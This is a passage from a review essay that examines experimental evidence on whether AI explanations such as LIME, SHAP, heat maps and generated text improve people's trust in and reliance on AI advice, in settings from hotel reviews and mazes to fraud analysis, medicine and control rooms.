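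The text raised average trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, and people's sense that they understood the model from 3.61 to 3.96. An earlier run with 63 people and text by GPT-4o gave similar results. People whose sense of understanding rose most also tended to gain most trust, and statistically the rise in perceived understanding accounted for almost all of the rise in trust. This fits the content view if people did understand more. But Truss and colleagues didn't test their understanding, and acknowledge that fluent text may have produced an illusion of it. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, people gave high ratings to explanations that did not help them predict the model's output.

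The text also did more than explain the charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to include any accuracy improvements reported in the original research. The text beside a chart of a suspect circuit board included the finding that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This evidence of performance is a good reason to trust the tool, but the chart alone did not include it. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be chance. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time working out the chart.

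Truss and colleagues had no comparison group that saw uninformative text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of what the text said from the effect of having any text. They measured trust with a single question about each prediction, and participants made no decisions with the models. The result shows that generated text can make people feel more confident about a chart, but the same effect could make an analyst feel more confident about a wrong fraud flag.

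### When more trust is useful

There is a sound practical case for raising trust. Nourani and colleagues point out that people may avoid an accurate system they do not trust, and that lost trust can be hard to win back. De Brito Duarte and colleagues mention the disuse of AI tools in healthcare. The paper mills in Lee and See's review lost money because operators rejected controllers that worked. If a bank's analysts ignore a fraud model that is right more often than they are, almost anything that persuades them to use it could improve their results.

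The objection is that the mere presence of an explanation can raise trust regardless of whether the advice is right. Suppose 80% of a model's flags are right, so the odds that any given flag is right are 4 to 1. If the software lists reasons beside every flag, wrong flags have them too, so seeing a list should leave the odds at 4 to 1.

The reasons listed could change how likely a flag is to be right. If a nonsensical reason appeared beside 10% of right flags and 30% of wrong ones, seeing one would lower the chance that the flag was right from 80% to 57%. Seeing a list without one would raise it only to 84%. In that case, it would be reasonable for people to lose more trust over bad reasons than they gain from good ones, as the students in Nourani and colleagues' study did.

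LIME works with any model, and a developer can add it to a bad one as easily as to a good one, so the presence of an explanation is little evidence that the tool is good. In the mushroom game, LIME raised trust scores by a similar amount for the 96% and the 60% accurate models. Participants with LIME did, however, follow the good model more often than people without explanations (93% of the time against 84%) and the poor model less often (75% against 84%). The content of the explanations may have helped them in a way the trust scale did not measure.

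Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. If real and empty explanations raise trust equally, the content of the real ones has added nothing to trust. The mushroom game, Kartikeya's study of LIME and the test of generated text all lacked the comparison with empty explanations.

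## Whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice

People become more accurate just by following a good AI more often, so to learn whether explanations help people judge advice, researchers have to look separately at the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Most experiments that do this have used online workers and tasks that need no professional training.

### When the AI is much better than the people it advises

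People are poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, but a simple classifier can be good at it. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers which reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine. Half the reviews in the collection came from a travel site and half from people paid to invent them. Each worker judged 20 reviews, and each version of the task had 80 workers. The classifier labeled 87% of the same reviews correctly.

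In one version, workers saw the classifier's answer and highlights on the ten most heavily weighted words, with darker shades for larger weights. The classifier was linear, so the highlights showed its actual weights, without LIME's approximation error.

| What workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's answer | 61.9% |
| Its answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
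| Its answer and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Its answer and a statement that it was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding highlights to the classifier's answer raised people's accuracy by nearly 11 points. Adding a single sentence about the classifier's accuracy instead raised it slightly more, although the sentence was the same for every review and so could not show which answers were wrong.

Workers who saw the highlights followed the classifier on 78.7% of reviews, compared with 73.4% for workers who saw random words highlighted. The second group still followed it significantly more often than workers who saw only its answer, so both the content of the highlights and their presence had some effect.

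Following the classifier more often explains nearly all of the gain. Someone who followed it on a random 78.7% of reviews and gave the opposite answer on the rest would score 71%, compared with 72.5% for the workers who saw highlights. The workers' accuracy and how often they followed the classifier also imply that they followed about 79% of its right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. Lai and Tan found no significant difference between these two rates.

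The workers would have scored 87% by accepting every answer. Raees and Papangelis do not count that as appropriate reliance, because people who accept everything are merely complying with the system. Compliance can still be useful, although an analyst who simply complies no longer checks the model. Fok and Weld point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that some rules require a human decision even where the AI is more accurate, and explanations can then bring people's results closer to the AI's.

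### When the AI and the people are evenly matched

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that many encouraging results came from tasks like the hotel reviews. They listed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's results, and in every one the AI alone would have done even better. In an experiment on house prices, for example, people's estimates were off by an average of $331,000 when they worked alone and $232,000 with the AI's help, while the AI's own estimates were off by $200,000.

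They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On beer and book reviews, which participants labeled as positive or negative, the AI was right 84% of the time. On law-school admission questions it was right 65% of the time, compared with 67% for people working alone. A participant who followed the AI every time would only match its accuracy. Participants earned a bonus for each right answer and, on the review tasks, an extra one if they scored above 90%.

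The experiments involved 1,626 people, with about 100 in each version of each task. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. For the reviews, some participants also saw LIME's highlights of the words that counted towards that answer. Bansal and colleagues found no software that could explain the answers to the law-school questions, so one of them wrote short arguments for each answer, based on an exam-preparation book.

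People labelled 82% of the beer reviews correctly on their own. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they got 89% right, which was also better than the AI alone. With LIME's highlights added, they got 88% right, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made no significant difference on the book reviews or the law-school questions either.

On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the overall scores, these gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This fits Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the law-school experiment, in which most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

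Phrases picked out by a person did not lead to significantly better results than LIME's, so poor explanations were probably not the main problem. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that ended negatively but whose highlighted first sentence was full of praise. A reader could easily stop at the praise. In a pilot study, explanations did less harm when the AI was wrong if the screen also highlighted words that counted against its answer.

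Everyone in these experiments saw the AI's confidence score, so the experiments measured what LIME adds to that score. The score may already have warned participants about the doubtful cases. The experiments do not show whether LIME would have helped people who saw only the AI's recommendation.

### Counting the switches

Schemmer and colleagues also used fake hotel reviews, but with LIME explanations. They measured RAIR (how often people switched to right advice after a wrong first answer) and RSR (how often people kept a right first answer against wrong advice). They analysed 199 of their 200 participants, about half of whom saw LIME's highlights. Each person judged 16 reviews. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but they chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

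| | Without explanations | With LIME |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

LIME users accepted right advice more often, though the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05). RSR fell by only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that LIME did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that would also have lowered RSR significantly. Stated trust hardly differed between the groups.

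This is one of the more favourable results for LIME, but it does not rule out that people simply followed advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. With about 100 people in each group, the data are compatible with a fall in RSR of up to 10 points, as large as the rise in RAIR.

The gain in accuracy was also small. The advice raised accuracy by 2.5 points with LIME and lowered it by 1.6 points without, a statistically significant difference. But accuracy with LIME was still only 56%, which is not far above guessing and not significantly better than people managed alone. They had little to gain from a classifier that was wrong half the time. The same classifier is right on 86% of ordinary reviews, and there the bigger problem would be that even LIME users ignored most of the advice that could have corrected them.

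A more recent experiment comes closer to the work of a control room. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to check alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. Participants needed some experience with AI or machine learning but did not have to be working operators. They all checked the same 20 alerts, 14 of which the software got right.

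One group of 19 saw only the software's verdict. Another had a dashboard that offered four kinds of explanation:

- SHAP weights for the alert
- charts of how each measurement affects the probability of an attack in general
- examples of what would have changed the verdict
- a tool for altering a measurement and running the model again

The third group could ask a chatbot about the same material, and it replied in ordinary sentences.

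| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Accuracy rose by 12 points with the dashboard, but dashboard users scored only 4 points higher than the 0.70 they would have got by agreeing with every verdict, and chatbot users only 1 point higher. When the software was wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot. Participants nevertheless rated the chatbot's explanations slightly higher than the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the two about equally.

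RSR may make the dashboard look worse than it was. If each decision was a plain yes or no to the software's verdict, the agreement and accuracy figures imply that people ended up accepting 76% of right verdicts and 70% of wrong ones without explanations, 93% and 70% with the dashboard, and 93% and 80% with the chatbot. On this calculation, dashboard users accepted no more wrong verdicts overall than people without explanations. They could have made up for the right answers they abandoned by correcting their answers in cases where they had at first made the same mistake as the software. RSR does not count those corrections. It also rests on few cases here, because the software was wrong only six times and RSR includes only the cases where the person disagreed with it at first.

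Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the three groups differed overall, not whether any particular two did, and each group had only 19 people. The experiment also can't show how much of the effect came from SHAP, because the dashboard combined it with other explanations. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately chose alerts on which the software's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, so the task was probably harder than judging real alerts would be.

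In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, half the participants also read the AI's reasons, which were given in words instead of weights. Those who read the reasons followed 74.6% of the right advice, compared with 69.9% for the others, a significant increase. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Their accuracy rose by about 3 points, but Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the reasons affected people's responses to right and wrong advice differently. As with the invented fraud analyst, following the AI more often raised accuracy because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

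The pattern was clearer when the screen also showed the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. People who saw these and the reasons followed 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% for people who saw only the overall verdict. But they rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. Even this group was right only 66.9% of the time, while the AI was right 75% of the time. Across the whole experiment, people overrode right advice in 20.8% of their decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so most of their rejections were mistakes.

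### The average across experiments

Single experiments with 50 or 200 people can easily give misleading results. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured how often people made the right choice. Haag made two comparisons:

| | Participants | Average gain in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
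|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI advice with explanations, compared with AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice, and explanations added little. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would be about one more right answer in every 100 decisions.

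Even this may overstate the benefit of explanations. Haag rated each study for features that could distort its results, such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants from the analysis. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which could be due to chance. An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles, published in 2022, also found a small gain that was not statistically significant.

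LIME- and SHAP-style explanations had an average effect of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first effect was significantly above zero, but the three did not differ significantly, so a bank can't conclude from them that lists of features work best. Some of the groups without explanations saw the AI's confidence as well as its recommendation, which might make the benefit of explanations look smaller than it would if those groups had seen only the recommendation.

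An average close to zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations changed many decisions, some for the better and some for the worse. Haag analysed only accuracy and so could not tell which was true. Bansal and colleagues' experiments fit the second possibility.

### What a list of features lets a person check

Fok and Weld account for these results by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that a list of influential features rarely does.

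They contrast two tasks in which the AI highlights text. In one, the AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so. That sentence settles the question, so the reader can stop there. In the other, the AI labels a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects and the theme. The review does contain that praise, and the praise did influence the AI, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find that out, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

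The fraud analyst's list is more like the film review. An analyst who sees "new country +0.54" can check within seconds that the payment came from a new country. This confirms one of the model's inputs but not that the payment is fraudulent, because a customer on holiday would trigger the same flag as a thief.

A strange reason might warn people that the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They think such warnings seldom help, because an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. Even when the warning is correct, the person still has to solve the case from scratch.

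On this view, fidelity matters less for a single decision than whether the explanation lets the analyst check the answer. A perfectly accurate account of a model's weights may not allow that. An encyclopedia sentence that supports the answer is useful even if the AI reached it some other way. Lai and Tan's highlights showed the classifier's true weights but did little to help workers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a model can and cannot do. This may have happened in the mushroom game, where players got feedback after every choice.

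Even an AI that is usually wrong can help people who can verify its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who sorts images into 1,000 classes with 80% accuracy alone gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they accept its correct answers and classify the remaining images themselves, which raises their accuracy to 82%. If they can't tell, they would do better to ignore the AI.

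To support their argument, Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies, each for one task. In 21 of them, people given explanations did not outperform the better of the AI alone and people alone. In three, they did, but they also did so without explanations. In the other five, they did so apparently because of the explanations. These were also the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's advice, and none of them used a list of feature weights.

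The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld already knew the experiments' results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five, a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had counted it among the studies in which the AI would have done better alone. The theory needs tests in which researchers vary how easy an answer is to verify and measure what people do.

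### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five such studies with 731 people. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the answer.

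Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, which was close to people's own accuracy in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could catch the mistake.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve by themselves, the drawn route made no difference to how often they accepted wrong answers. It made no clear difference in mazes of 25 by 25 squares either, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected one. In the largest mazes, of 50 by 50 squares, people with the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. They could quickly trace the route through a maze that would take a long time to solve.

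Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave some participants the route in words ("left, up, right"), which they had to follow square by square. In the medium and large mazes, these people accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawn line, and about as many as people with no explanation. The words described the same kind of route as the line, and the AI's advice and mistakes stayed the same, so this comparison is good evidence that the effort of checking matters.

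In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version. The design is also hard to copy in practice, because software that could recognise the illegal step could reject the route without asking anyone.

With or without the drawn route, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right answer in a large maze earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. Overreliance therefore depends partly on incentives, and results from poorly paid online workers may not apply to people with more at stake. But a reward can only encourage people to check, which doesn't help if the explanation gives them nothing conclusive to look for.

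The maze studies are the clearest case here of explanations reducing overreliance, but they depend on an unusual feature of mazes: a route is a complete argument for the answer, and a single wall across it disproves that argument. LIME's list offers no such proof, because every item on it can be correct when the payment is honest, and a missing or odd item does not show that the payment is honest. To settle the question, the analyst may have to phone the customer, which takes just as long with the list as without it.

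## What happens when professionals use explanations at work

The doctor in Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example could use medical training to judge whether LIME's reasons made sense. The online workers who judged hotel reviews and used cars had no comparable training, so professionals might get more from an explanation than those workers did. But professionals already have their own ways of making decisions, and an explanation helps only if it adds something to those methods.

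### Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test of LIME on working operators. The researchers recruited three professional fraud analysts experienced with an online retailer's fraud-detection system. The system automatically approved most payments with low risk scores and declined those with high ones, and the analysts reviewed the payments in between. The researchers used only payments from this middle band and chose equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate ones, so guessing would be right about half the time.

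In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each payment and its history. In the second they also saw the model's risk score, and in the third they also saw an explanation of the score. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six of the model's 111 features in plain words, with red for features that raised the risk score and green for those that lowered it. The lists had the same format for all three methods, so the analysts could judge them only by their content.

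| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

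The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the data. When they also saw the model's score, they took a quarter less time but did barely better than guessing. Jesus and colleagues suggest the reason may be that scores in the middle band are close to the model's decision threshold, where its predictions are least certain. Explanations recovered between half and four fifths of the lost accuracy, mainly because the analysts blocked fewer honest payments.

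None of these gains over the score alone was statistically significant. Even the 11-point fall in accuracy was significant only because Jesus and colleagues accepted a 10% risk of a false positive instead of the usual 5% (p = 0.08). The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order and saw different payments in each, so practice may explain some of the extra speed and harder cases may explain some of the lost accuracy.

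The analysts rated each explanation, and LIME scored significantly lower than both other methods on whether it had helped them decide faster. They did take longer with LIME than with TreeInterpreter. No two methods differed significantly in rated usefulness. Jesus and colleagues think the analysts disliked LIME because its lists of features hardly varied. A feature listed for nearly every payment is little help in judging any one of them. LIME used only 34 of the 111 features, and one of them appeared in 90% of its lists. TreeInterpreter used 107, and its most common feature appeared in 45%.

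Half the payments in this experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts normally see, and all mistakes counted equally. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues changed both of these conditions in a second experiment with the same three analysts and the same retailer, reported in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024). They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and used 500 payments in each arm. The analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work. Two new arms served as placebos, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

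Amarasinghe and colleagues measured how much revenue wrong decisions cost the retailer, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the values they chose, this "percent dollar regret" is:

regret = (0.8 × honest payments blocked + 3 × fraudulent payments approved) / (4 × all honest payments)

Each term is the total dollar value of those payments. Blocking an honest $100 payment costs $80 on average, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 of future business from that customer. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300, which includes the refund, lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. An honest $100 payment that goes through is worth $400, including future business.

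Suppose the analysts review 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. If they approve everything, they are right 85% of the time, more often than in any condition of the experiment. But they lose $4,500 of a possible $34,000, a regret of 13%. Analysts can therefore become more accurate just by blocking fewer payments, without making the retailer better off.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Average time |
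|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

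LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret, but none of the three explanation methods differed significantly from the score alone on either measure. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts significantly, by about 16 and 14 seconds per payment. The times include a ten-minute penalty for every escalation, so about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations. Regret was similar with real explanations and with placebos.

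Real explanations nevertheless made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision for 12% of payments with the data alone and 24% with the score, and real explanations raised this share by more than ten percentage points. Random and irrelevant features gave no such boost. This fits the view that people judge the content of an explanation, but the extra confidence did not come with better decisions.

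Each condition had 500 payments, of which only about 75 (15%) were fraudulent. The ten-point drop in the share of fraud caught with explanations is therefore a difference of seven or eight payments, and the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. The conditions again ran in a fixed order, with the placebos last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful lists by then. The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions, which they told Amarasinghe and colleagues was an important difference from their normal work.

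Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one, and say that the first experiment attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The effect of the score is what reversed, from lowering accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment to raising it by 6 in the second. Explanations had no statistically detectable benefit beyond the score in either experiment. Both results come from the same three people in one workplace, so it would be useful to repeat the test elsewhere.

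### Doctors and other clinicians

Medical experiments have had many more participants, though most used written cases or images instead of real patients. The Hospitalist describes a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in the journal JAMA. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half the participants saw an AI's predictions with explanations based on the patient's chest X-ray, and the rest saw the predictions alone.

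According to Healthcare Dive, a standard model's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points compared with working unaided, and by 4.4 points when the predictions came with explanations. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The explanations did reveal the bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Most students in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment noticed a similar flaw, but they had ten photographs to compare and had to say whether they trusted the model. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient, so even if they noticed that the AI had relied on bone density, they still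 had to work out the diagnosis themselves, which is the difficulty Fok and Weld identified.

Another experiment tested whether the type of explanation matters. It involved 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right on six of them. Half of the experimental conditions used local explanations, which were boxes around the abnormal parts of the X-ray. The other half used what the researchers called global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

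| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

The boxes led to significantly more correct diagnoses than typical examples did when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the difference was small and could be due to chance, and physicians missed the correct diagnosis about three quarters of the time with either type of explanation. The boxes were particularly helpful for a rib fracture, which is easy to overlook, because they showed physicians where to look. When the AI's advice was right, 64% of physicians who saw a box diagnosed the fracture correctly, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example.

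The researchers concluded that physicians placed more "simple trust" in the boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. This measure describes reliance rather than an attitude. It divides how closely a physician's diagnosis matched the AI's by the time taken, so boxes would score higher if they simply took less time to look at than a second X-ray. Physicians' own ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation. Three radiologists designed the explanations by hand, which may have made them clearer than anything LIME would produce. No group saw the advice alone, so the experiment could not show whether either type was better than no explanation.

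Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) compared AI advice with and without an explanation in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 patients, some with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's recommended doses, and some with those doses and a list of the features that mattered most.

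The AI's advice shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour from what they chose without advice. When the advice included the list of features, the shift was 85 ml per hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. So the explanation did not add to the AI's influence on the doctors.

The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5, and some commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. Experts do not agree on the correct dose for such patients, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure how much doctors changed their doses but not whether the changes were improvements. The explanations might have made doctors more selective without changing the average shift in dose.

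A more realistic experiment also found that AI advice often changes prescriptions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians prescribed for simulated patients before and after seeing an AI's suggestion, and they changed the dose of at least one drug in 105 of 228 trials. Physicians whose first doses were unusual did not accept unsafe recommendations significantly more often than others.

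More detailed explanations can also be a burden. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was 81% accurate. The AI first gave only a diagnosis, then added the probability of each diagnosis, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence. Mental effort did not change significantly, but the clinicians reported more stress when the AI added the location. Because everyone saw the stages in the same order, fatigue might also have contributed.

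That paper's abstract says that high confidence scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance, but the results do not support this. Trust rose by only 0.10 points on the rating scale, which could be chance. The evidence for overreliance is that accuracy fell by 1.5 points with high-confidence advice. The paper reports this fall as significant, but reports a much larger fall of 8.7 points with low-confidence advice as not significant. It probably swapped the two p-values. If so, the significant fall was with low-confidence advice, and may have happened because those cases were harder.

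Reviews of clinical studies also find mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of explanations and performance, of which five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Of ten studies of clinicians' attitudes, four found that trust rose, three that it fell and three that it did not change. Some of the falls were desirable because the advice being explained was wrong.

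Clinicians can sound more positive about explanations when researchers ask them directly. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* describes a survey in which 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Nagendran and colleagues' experiment with doctors shows why such answers predict behaviour poorly.

### Heat maps that improved inspection

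The best result for professionals comes from a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues. Workers at an electronics factory inspected product photos for defects, and radiologists inspected chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone had an AI's advice, and some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced it. The heat maps raised the factory workers' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% and the radiologists' by 4.7 percentage points. Both gains were statistically significant and far larger than the one extra right answer per 100 decisions that Haag's pooled estimate suggests.

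Both these participants and the fraud analysts had relevant expertise and a realistic task. The important difference is probably what the explanations let them check. A defect on a circuit board is in a particular place, so a heat map can point to it and the worker can look there to see whether something is wrong. If the highlighted area looks normal, the worker has some reason to doubt the AI, although the defect could be elsewhere. A flag such as "new country" gives a fraud analyst no such way to check the AI's answer.

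On this account, the heat map makes the AI's answer quicker to verify, much as the line drawn through the maze did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments. Like Fok and Weld's encyclopedia sentence, it might do so even if it did not reflect how the AI reached its answer. The boxes in the chest X-ray experiment did not come from a model, yet they helped physicians more than a typical example did. So if people inspect better with heat maps, that is not good evidence that the maps are faithful.

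Heat maps do not help with every medical image, however. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a saliency heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues' explanations also used the X-ray, but did not keep the biased model from misleading clinicians.

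One reason may be that a decision often depends on more than whether something is present at a certain spot. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied radiologists who used an AI to determine how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions and catch local errors. But the radiologists found it insufficient for complex staging decisions because it did not show how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage. Checking a circuit board is more like checking one lesion than staging a cancer.

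### Control rooms and production lines

Industrial operators usually watch many sensors rather than judge a single picture, and they want to know why a process is changing and what to do about it. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested a forecasting tool with 14 control-room operators, eight from a copper mine and six from a pulp mill. The tool predicted copper recovery at the mine and pulp quality at the mill. A table showed how important each sensor was to the forecast, and the operators could open a graph of each sensor's readings.

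Most operators did not understand the table at first. It helped them decide which sensors to look at, but those who knew less about AI assumed that an important sensor was one that would cause the predicted change. Some operators at the pulp mill did not understand why the quality measurement was important for predicting itself. Recent quality is a good predictor of future quality, but it does not explain why the quality is changing. At the mine, the table also included variables such as the day of the month, which operators do not use to control the process.

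Many operators also misunderstood what the tool could do. Most thought the model would adjust the important features by itself to improve its results, and a few believed it could directly control the process. They were used to automatic controls that act on the plant. An operator who expects the model to do the same might wait for it to correct a problem that it can only predict.

Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, describe a further test with the same operators. The researchers covered the forecast with paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. Of the 13 operators whose behaviour they report, only four used the explanations. The others made their own forecast of the process from the sensors they normally rely on. At the mine, some of those sensors were missing from the dashboard, so the operators struggled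 to find the information they needed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone was not enough for these operators. They also suggest that operators would trust the model more if its explanations featured the variables operators consider important, even if the model does not use them in the same way. Such explanations might make the forecast easier to assess, but they would be less faithful to the model. If the model relied on a faulty sensor that the operators seldom checked, an explanation based on the sensors they prefer would hide the problem.

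Operators at a German power plant were much more positive about a similar feature. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed five of them a dashboard that detected abnormal conditions and offered several kinds of explanation (*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*). All five gave their highest rating to a chart of how much each sensor contributed to the anomaly. They said it would help them decide where to send a colleague to find and fix the fault.

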